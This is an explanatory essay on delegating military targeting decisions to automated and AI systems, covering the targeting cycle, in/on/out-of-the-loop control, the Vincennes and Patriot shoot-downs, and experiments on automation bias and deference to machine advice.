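# Delegating military decisions to AI systems: the human in the loop and where it breaks down

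## What it means to hand a military decision to a machine

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, write intelligence reports, propose plans of attack and guide weapons. Some of this software only advises people, while some can pick out a target and fire without anyone approving the shot. Most governments respond to worries about both by promising that a human will stay "in the loop". This promise is vague because a single air strike involves dozens of decisions, which different people make over hours or months, and a human could be present at one of them while software makes most of the others.

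Delegating a decision means giving another person or a machine the authority to make it within limits fixed beforehand. Armies have always delegated decisions to people. Delegation to machines takes two main forms. A decision-support system sorts information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Autonomous weapons do not have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines among them.

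### One strike, step by step

Soldiers use the term "targeting cycle" for the whole sequence of finding a possible target, checking it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO's version is nearly the same. Suppose a joint force bombs a warehouse to cut off an enemy army's supplies.

The commander begins by stating the aim and the restrictions, including limits on harm to civilians. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes AI support for this step as more aspiration than fact, though wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

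Then staff develop targets, and software can make many of the choices at this stage. Analysts study the enemy's supply system as a whole, verify the intelligence, check each candidate against the law and the commander's aims, then nominate and rank those that pass. A program can first decide which data people see. Nobody can watch all the drone footage, so it flags some clips and passes over the rest. It can also help decide what counts as a target. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that nominate a person because his daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion. The same method could pick out the warehouse because its lorry traffic resembles that at known ammunition depots. Someone, possibly an engineer working long before the war, had to choose how close the resemblance must be.

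The next step is to choose a weapon and estimate the damage to people and things nearby. Computers have helped with this for years. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), based on military documents, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, names one program that calculates how well a weapon will work and another that estimates collateral damage. The commander uses the damage estimate to make a legal judgement, because the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the estimate is based on a warehouse being empty at night when families are sleeping there, the commander will rely on too low a figure for civilian harm.

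The commander then approves a list of targets and assigns forces to carry out the strike. The Air Force divides the final hunt into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), colloquially called the "kill chain". Software can track the lorries, propose a time to strike when the fewest people are nearby and, in some systems, release the weapon.

Software can also take part in assessment, the last step in the cycle. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, that when the data systems behind a decision also measure its effects, staff may infer the outcome without observing it. If the lorries stop coming to the warehouse after the strike, a program that tracks only lorries will record a success whether the warehouse held shells or flour, and the next list of targets will build on that record.

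The warehouse is an example of what the Air Force calls deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. Under Air Force doctrine, the steps stay the same in substance, but staff may have to finish them in minutes, often by doing several at once. According to the manual, staff then have less time to coordinate and to match the weapon to the target, and commanders must weigh the added risk to civilians and friendly troops against the risk of losing the target. These pressures predate AI and are a large part of why it appeals to commanders.

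### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the specific action.

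Phrases like "in the loop" make sense only when they refer to a specific action. The officer who approves the strike on the warehouse is in the loop for the release of the bomb. By then the file already contains a building, a ranking, a weapon and an estimate of casualties. The officer can refuse, but cannot choose a building that the software never displayed or notice a clip that it left out. If software produced most of the file, the officer has a veto over a decision whose content came mostly from the software.

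Ekelhof argues that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the moment when a weapon selects and strikes a target, while most target selection happens earlier, in target development. She estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A government could therefore have a human fire every weapon and still automate most of the work of choosing targets.

Her account also shows how people who never touch a weapon can exert real control over what it hits. In NATO, political leaders approve broad sets of permissible targets before the targeting cycle starts, and boards of lawyers, planners and commanders review the candidates several times. She also thinks that software might increase human control by giving staff a better picture of the battlefield. That depends on whether the earlier reviews remain substantive once software supplies the material for them.

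Having a human at the last step does not always make an operation safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of a US Navy F/A-18 launching from an aircraft carrier by catapult. The flight computer sets the angle that the aircraft needs, and manual correction makes a crash more likely, so the flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy can rehearse thousands of times under nearly the same conditions. Decisions about whether a warehouse is a lawful target vary much more, so the example is weak evidence about whether human control makes targeting safer.

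### Advice and action

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ most clearly when they make mistakes. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a person has to believe a decision-support system's mistaken output and act on it before the civilian is attacked. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Protecting against direct risk means restricting the weapon beforehand, by type of target, area and length of operation, and giving operators a way to stop it. Protection against indirect risk depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

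Armed forces have used automated weapons for a fairly long time. Sari (2026) observes that they have used them mainly against objects such as incoming missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent, and he expects advances in AI to widen the range of both targets and settings. Forces already use decision-support systems in places where civilians are present, because many of these systems are meant to sort people and buildings.

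A system can move between these categories during a single shift. The American Patriot air-defence system uses the same hardware in manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A recommendation engine can change category without anyone switching modes. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it proposes. Whether this has happened depends on how the operator behaves, so engineers cannot determine it by inspecting the software.

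Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors that come up throughout this subject. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or missing what it failed to flag, when other evidence should have prevented the error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where the user acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where the user does nothing because no alert came. In the warehouse case, bombing the flour store on the program's advice would be an error of commission. Overlooking the real depot next door because the program didn't flag it would be an error of omission, and much harder for an inquiry to find. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement.

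Different weaknesses matter in different systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that framing effects (being swayed by how a choice is presented) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) are highly relevant to decision-support tools. They may have no effect on a system that handles the whole defence against incoming missiles, since no user interprets its output during the engagement. Automation bias can still do harm before the engagement, by making commanders too relaxed about the limits such a system needs.

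### How commanders delegate to people

Western armies have a worked-out theory of delegation called mission command, in which the superior states the aim and the limits and the subordinate chooses the means. The U.S. Army's 2012 manual defined mission command as command through mission orders that enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Subordinates need this freedom because headquarters is the last to learn when the enemy does something unexpected or a road turns out to be impassable. Air Force doctrine adds that an adversary may cut communications altogether, so people at every level must be able to decide without contact with their superiors.

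Delegation is difficult to do honestly, even between people who have trained together for years. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists seven principles for a later edition of the manual: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In it, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, concedes that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice often differed from doctrine.

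Air Force doctrine tells commanders to delegate the authority to attack to the command post that has the best information and direct contact with the people operating the weapons. For planned missions, this authority normally passes to the aircrew, who must follow the written instructions and the rules of engagement. For certain sensitive targets, it may stay at a level above the joint force commander.

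An autonomous weapon with a fixed list of target types, a boundary on the map and a time limit resembles a subordinate with a mission order, and a radar computer tracking six missiles sometimes has better information than a human. But delegating to a subordinate also depends on shared understanding and initiative, which these machines lack. A lieutenant who knows why a warehouse matters can call off the attack on seeing refugees climb down from the lorries, even if the order didn't mention refugees. An autonomous weapon applies a general decision that somebody made earlier. Blanchard and Bruun note that the user judges whether an attack is lawful before activating the weapon, and that this judgement can go out of date while the weapon is still running if the environment changes or the operation is long.

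Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a subordinate in who is responsible. A commander who delegates to a subordinate remains answerable for choosing that person and setting the limits, and the subordinate answers for what he or she then does. When the delegate is a machine, nobody answers for the subordinate's part. The law is fairly clear that legal responsibility for the result cannot pass to software, even if the authority to decide does in practice. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, stressed that the humans using a system must comply with the law, since the system itself cannot.

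Investigators may not be able to find the responsible human. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the output of complex software may come with no usable explanation, and that it reflects choices by many designers, testers, commanders and operators. Some writers therefore fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the decisive choice. Kahn is less worried because she expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground. Such rules would identify a responsible officer, but whether that officer deserves the blame depends on what he or she could have known and changed. A ship's captain can usually know and change more than someone approving the output of a program that nobody on the staff can explain.

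### How oversight might wear away

Armed forces could end up having people approve targets without looking, though few plan to, through a series of small steps that are each reasonable. Annett and Giordano describe most of these steps. As the software takes over more of the filtering and ranking, the human moves from decision-maker to supervisor, while the pace of operations leaves less time to think. When the system performs well, people question it less. Continuous checking takes up the time the software was supposed to save, so people are tempted to give it up. The Canadian think tank CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that once a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting, human judgement risks becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective".

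Staffing also belongs in the argument, because a tool that saves labour gives its owners a reason to cut staff. The full argument has six steps, each a factual claim that evidence could support or undermine.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More recommendations | Nominations per day rise after the software arrives | Numbers stay flat, or the software mostly weeds out weak candidates |
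| Less time for each | Records show fewer minutes of review per target | Reviewers grow in number, or the software removes clerical work and leaves the time for judgement intact |
| Confidence built on past successes | Reviewers question less after a run of good results, though the error rate has not changed | Reviewers catch planted errors as often in the sixth month as in the first week |
| Skipped checks | Files lack a second source, or testing stops once units have the system | Checks continue at the same rate during heavy fighting |
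| Thinner staffing | Units remove analysts or lawyers and cite the software as the reason | Units move the people they have freed into verification |
| Approval as a formality | Reviewers pass wrong recommendations as readily as right ones | Reviewers reject wrong recommendations far more often than right ones |

The average time available to review each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. Six reviewers working ten hours each have 3,600 minutes in total, which allows half an hour per target for 120 targets and three minutes per target for 1,200. If the unit then decides that two reviewers are enough, each of the 1,200 targets gets one minute. Commanders and budget officers can prevent a rise in volume from shortening reviews by increasing staffing to match.

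There is some evidence about which way those choices go. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using Maven, a US targeting system, performed as well with twenty people as a cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. The figures cover total staff and don't show how many of those people were checking targets, or whether the twenty had as much time for each check as the larger cell did.

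The closest experimental evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people reading pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, participants relied on the advice significantly more, and when it was wrong, their performance fell further than time pressure alone would explain. The study also found that automation bias was not the main bias, and that AI help appeared to reduce the overall loss of accuracy that time pressure caused in people working alone. A hurried reviewer may therefore do better on average with AI but worse in the cases where it errs, which are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

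Confidence has the best support in earlier research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system errs independently in 2 percent of cases, a reviewer has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors in the first fifty recommendations. The reviewer's confidence would then rest on real experience, but the system would still make about twenty mistakes over a thousand targets.

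The chain can also break. In a survey experiment, Kahn and colleagues found cadets at the US Military Academy less prone to these errors than members of the public of similar age and education. This suggests that training may help, though an online questionnaire does not reproduce combat conditions such as prolonged sleep loss. Officers with algorithm aversion, who distrust the tool, will not drift into obeying it either. Annett and Giordano call the cognitive effects "measurable" but report no measurements, so their essay is better read as a set of hypotheses. In its second part, they argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, rather than from autonomy itself. They propose compulsory human checkpoints above set thresholds of escalation, outputs that users can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. Checkpoints alone would not do much, because a hurried reviewer can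 rush through them.

Human review, the final link, is the hardest to judge from outside. A unit that approves 99 percent of recommendations may be negligent, or it may have an excellent system. It is more useful to compare how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations with how often they reject right ones. If they reject 5 percent of each, their approval is no evidence that a target is sound. Armed forces could measure this by planting errors among the recommendations in exercises. In war, whether a recommendation was right may stay unknown for months or forever, and armed forces rarely publish their records.

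Two shoot-downs, several wars, experiments, an American rule and the treaty talks in Geneva provide evidence on three questions. The first is whether a commander may hand a given decision to a machine at all, even one that performs well. This is partly a moral and legal question, and diplomats discuss it under the name of "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand and can influence a use of force well enough to be answerable for it. The second is how anyone would know when to trust the machine. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability on the task warrants, and it requires test results from conditions resembling the real ones. The third is whether human review holds up when there are many targets, little time and an enemy shooting back.

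## Two shoot-downs: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Official investigators have examined the worst mistakes of air-defence crews in detail. In both the Aegis combat system on US Navy cruisers and the US Army's Patriot batteries, radar detects an object, a computer tracks it and helps to sort friend from enemy, and either the crew or the computer launches an interceptor. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen.

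Neither system used machine learning, in which software derives its criteria from examples. People wrote the rules, such as which speeds and flight paths indicate a missile. The human side of these failures still applies to newer systems, because however the software produces a threat symbol, the person looking at it must decide whether to believe it in the time left, usually without seeing the reasons. Investigators could find the faulty rule in Patriot and say how to tighten it. Faults in a trained network may be harder to repair because it may contain no such rule.

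### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark a year earlier, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from the same airfield, which airliners and warplanes shared.

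The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
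| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain proposed to fire at 20 miles; his superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first |
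| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A coordinator began reporting a descent, and the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

The aircraft climbed throughout, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and sent a single transponder code in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use.

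Aegis supplied the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder codes, and people had to work out what these meant. It did not label the aircraft an airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that the system identified a civilian aircraft. Kahn and colleagues repeat this in their study of West Point cadets and present the case as a crew rejecting a correct output. The official record doesn't support that. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

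The F-14 label came from a misread transponder signal. Military aircraft can reply in a separate mode, Mode II, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used a particular Mode II code. The identification supervisor saw that code on a small indicator at his console. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but the indicator's listening zone did not move with the aircraft and stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried it to the ship. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor had announced an F-14 to the whole room.

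The false descent is harder to explain. The four large screens in front of the senior officers showed the track, its course and its label, but could not show its altitude in real time, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. The information coordinator, whose own readout must have shown a climb, called out falling altitudes whenever the voice circuit was free, and was eventually shouting them. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty allowed that the coordinator might simply have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

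The captain relied on the air-warfare officer beside him, who accepted the reports without looking at the readout on his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer testified. The usual double check was also weaker because the captain had moved this officer, his best in air warfare, to his side from the post that normally coordinated air defence, and left a less experienced man there. The air-warfare officer now also had to act as radio talker, which left him less time to assess the track.

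The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide after he first heard of the threat. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had under a minute, because the gunboats held his attention for most of the rest. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment across the room. When one officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

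The captain was fully in the loop. The missiles could not launch until he turned a key, so the airliner would have been spared if he had done nothing. But he believed he might lose his ship if he waited, and the airliner had not answered the warnings. Its pilots were probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and Fogarty judged the warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

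The senior officers disagreed about how much the bad altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they probably did not settle the decision, because even without the F-14 label the track would have remained an assumed enemy heading for the ship. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired had he relied only on Aegis data. Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, lend some support to the view that the information was good enough. Two of her crew recalled judging the track to be a regular airline flight, and her captain dismissed it as a threat. The aircraft wasn't flying at the Sides, though, which made it easier for those aboard to stay calm.

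Mistaken beliefs about the aircraft persisted after the engagement. The Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and the first official account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, described the aircraft as diving outside its corridor. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Analysts matched that figure to the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit.

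### One minute in Kuwait

Unlike Aegis on the Vincennes, Patriot's computer assigned a type to each object it detected, and in 2003 it assigned the wrong type to an RAF Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this error led to the loss of the aircraft at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq.

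The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer had assigned that symbol because the aircraft's flight path fitted the criteria for such a missile and the aircraft's transponder gave no friendly reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

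The Patriot crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

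The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they vetoed the launch, they would be risking their lives on the symbol being wrong, and nothing on the screen suggested it was. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

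On 2 April, Patriot crews made a similar mistake near Karbala, south of Baghdad. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) adds that their command centre also mistook the jet for a missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre's staff believed they had to act fast and ordered the targeted battery to launch status. Two interceptors then launched and killed White.

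More people took part in this decision than in the one about the Tornado, and none of them stopped it. The two matching reports came from the same type of system, so a shared flaw could have produced both, even though they seemed to confirm each other. Central Command's published summary did not explain why the batteries were wrong. One possible cause is a false track, since a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes operators at a Patriot battery seeing incoming ballistic missiles that sometimes did not exist. Without a published cause, it is hard to say whether a better-trained crew would have caught the error.

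The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. The panel put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, and concluded that with so many friendly aircraft, even very unlikely failures could kill their crews.

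A made-up error rate shows why. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 50 alarms, of which 41 would be false. An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong four times out of five, even though the software had classified 99.9 percent of sorties correctly. At one mistake in ten thousand sorties, about four alarms in thirteen would still be false. Trusting the system made sense in the heavy missile attack its designers had in mind, because most alarms would then be real.

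Investigators blamed no individual for the deaths on the airliner or the Tornado. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes. Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted within their procedures and rules of engagement. American commands were examining their own people, and outsiders may find them lenient. Still, a person had approved the shot in both cases, and the armed forces held no one to account.

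### How the Army and the Navy used their machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two services because their systems offer nearly the same choice of modes.

| Who does what | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Identification rules that the crew can switch on separately | Automatic identification |
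| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| The computer fires unless a person halts it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the Army's training said that crews were given rote drills when they needed practice in judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that some of the 2003 incidents happened in automatic mode's less automated alternative, semi-automatic mode, where a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Drawing on more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, Hawley (2017) argued in *Patriot Wars* that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

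The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several of them work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the transponder equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact. But it also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Such a rule can undo much of the benefit of a sceptical crew because it treats silence as evidence of hostility. Neither Flight 655 nor the Tornado gave the reply the crew wanted.

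Three shoot-downs don't show that one service's approach is safer, because nobody has published how many engagements each system handled correctly under comparable conditions, and the services faced different threats. The manual also dates from after the Vincennes shoot-down, so it is weak evidence of what the ship's crew had learned. The comparison does show that a service's choice of default mode and training affects how much control its crews have. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That fits the missing altitude on the Aegis screens better than it fits Patriot, where the Army could have narrowed the criteria, loaded the codes and changed the drills without building a new weapon.

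### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about control rooms and cockpits that explains part of what went wrong. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching something that almost never goes wrong. Their skills also fade without use, though they need them most when conditions are abnormal. Nor can they properly check a computer that works faster than they do and uses more information. Operators may therefore need more training as automation becomes more reliable.

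The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a common illustration. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed measurements, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall they failed to recognise. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation had given pilots fewer chances to practise flying by hand in difficult conditions.

Her argument fits the Tornado case only in part. Her point about checking fits best, because the Army asked the Patriot crew to verify the computer's classification in a minute, using mostly the same data that had misled the computer. There is no sign that the crew had stopped paying attention, since they noticed the symbol and ran the transponder check. It is also unclear whether they had lost a skill, because the Army had never taught them to spot false alarms.

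Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, often with little support. This less familiar part of her paper applies well to the Vincennes. Aegis detected and tracked the airliner very well, but the crew had to decide what it was, with the most useful number in small print. The usual reading of Bainbridge, in which a bored operator trusts a machine that then fails, fits poorly because the crew were overloaded and Aegis was working. "Algorithm aversion" isn't quite right either, because the air-warfare officer never looked at the computer's altitude, so nobody weighed it against the coordinator's. He trusted a colleague too much, and more suspicion of machines would have made that worse.

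The recommended remedies therefore differed. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more involvement and control, though it accepted that heavy missile attacks had called for a largely automatic design. The officers on the Vincennes already controlled every step that mattered. Extra control helps when operators have independent information and enough time to use it, and a working data link would have brought the Patriot crew closer to that. For Aegis, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested displaying whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending", so that a captain could see it without waiting to be told.

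## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Accident inquiries seldom cover the occasions when a crew caught a machine's error, so nobody can work out from a handful of accidents how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. Researchers can measure this by giving many people the same task and deciding beforehand which advice will be wrong. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues did this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, picked from an earlier survey to match the cadets in age and education.

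### Ten aircraft against the clock

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. The answer depended on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five of these were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

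After answering, participants usually received a message with a teammate's opinion. The message described the teammate as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. No AI produced the advice, which the researchers had randomised so that it was wrong about half the time. Participants saw only a one-line verdict and could not chat with the teammate, although Defense One (2026) described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot".

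The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These figures are more useful for judging a reviewer, though the cadets' rate is based on only twenty errors and could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 12 percent.

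Even these rates leave out some mistakes, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no need to switch when wrong advice agreed with it. During practice, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11 percent of the time, and the public about 35 percent. Many of the civilians probably had little idea what they were looking at, so they had good reason to listen to a teammate.

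The study also probably did not measure deference to machines in particular. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers about as often for the human analyst (6.1 percent) as for the AI (6.5 percent). The difference among the public was also small.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were warier of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. However, participants' background in AI did not predict their errors once the analysis accounted for which group they belonged to. This counts against the idea that teaching cadets about AI made the difference. Selective admission or military training in general could explain it instead. The public also answered in 2022, three years before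 the cadets, when fewer people had used AI for advice.

### What the "algorithm aversion" figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, but the study's totals don't support this.

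According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the reported totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. Each of 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and AI advice should have come in four ninths of them, or about 524 rounds. The reported total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds, and the reported total is 1,592.

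About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. The study counts 229 of them (89 percent) as algorithm aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 percent of those rounds, although they had got 77 percent right in practice. It is much more likely that most of these cadets had the right answer from the start, saw the AI agree, and kept it. The analysis seems to have coded them as rejecting the advice because they didn't switch. The public's figures have the same pattern, with 718 cases of "aversion" in roughly 796 rounds.

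The 44 to 45 percent figure is therefore not evidence of distrust, and the comparison with automation bias is not valid either. The finding that cadets showed less automation bias still holds, because that measure counts actual switches to a wrong answer. How often either group refused a valid correction is still unknown. A count limited to rounds where the AI and the participant disagreed would mostly answer this. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

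### Why an earlier experiment found far more deference

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to a public sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, since such people know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this expectation, with the predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rising from 20 percent for people with the least background in AI to 25 percent for those in the middle, then falling to 16 percent for those with the most. But these figures count switches after both right and wrong advice, so they reveal little about who relies on AI mistakenly.

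Skill at the task also mattered. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to the machine much more often. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then 423 online. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

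When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their decision on whether to kill contradicted their first identification in 62 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent. Participants changed their answers even though the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

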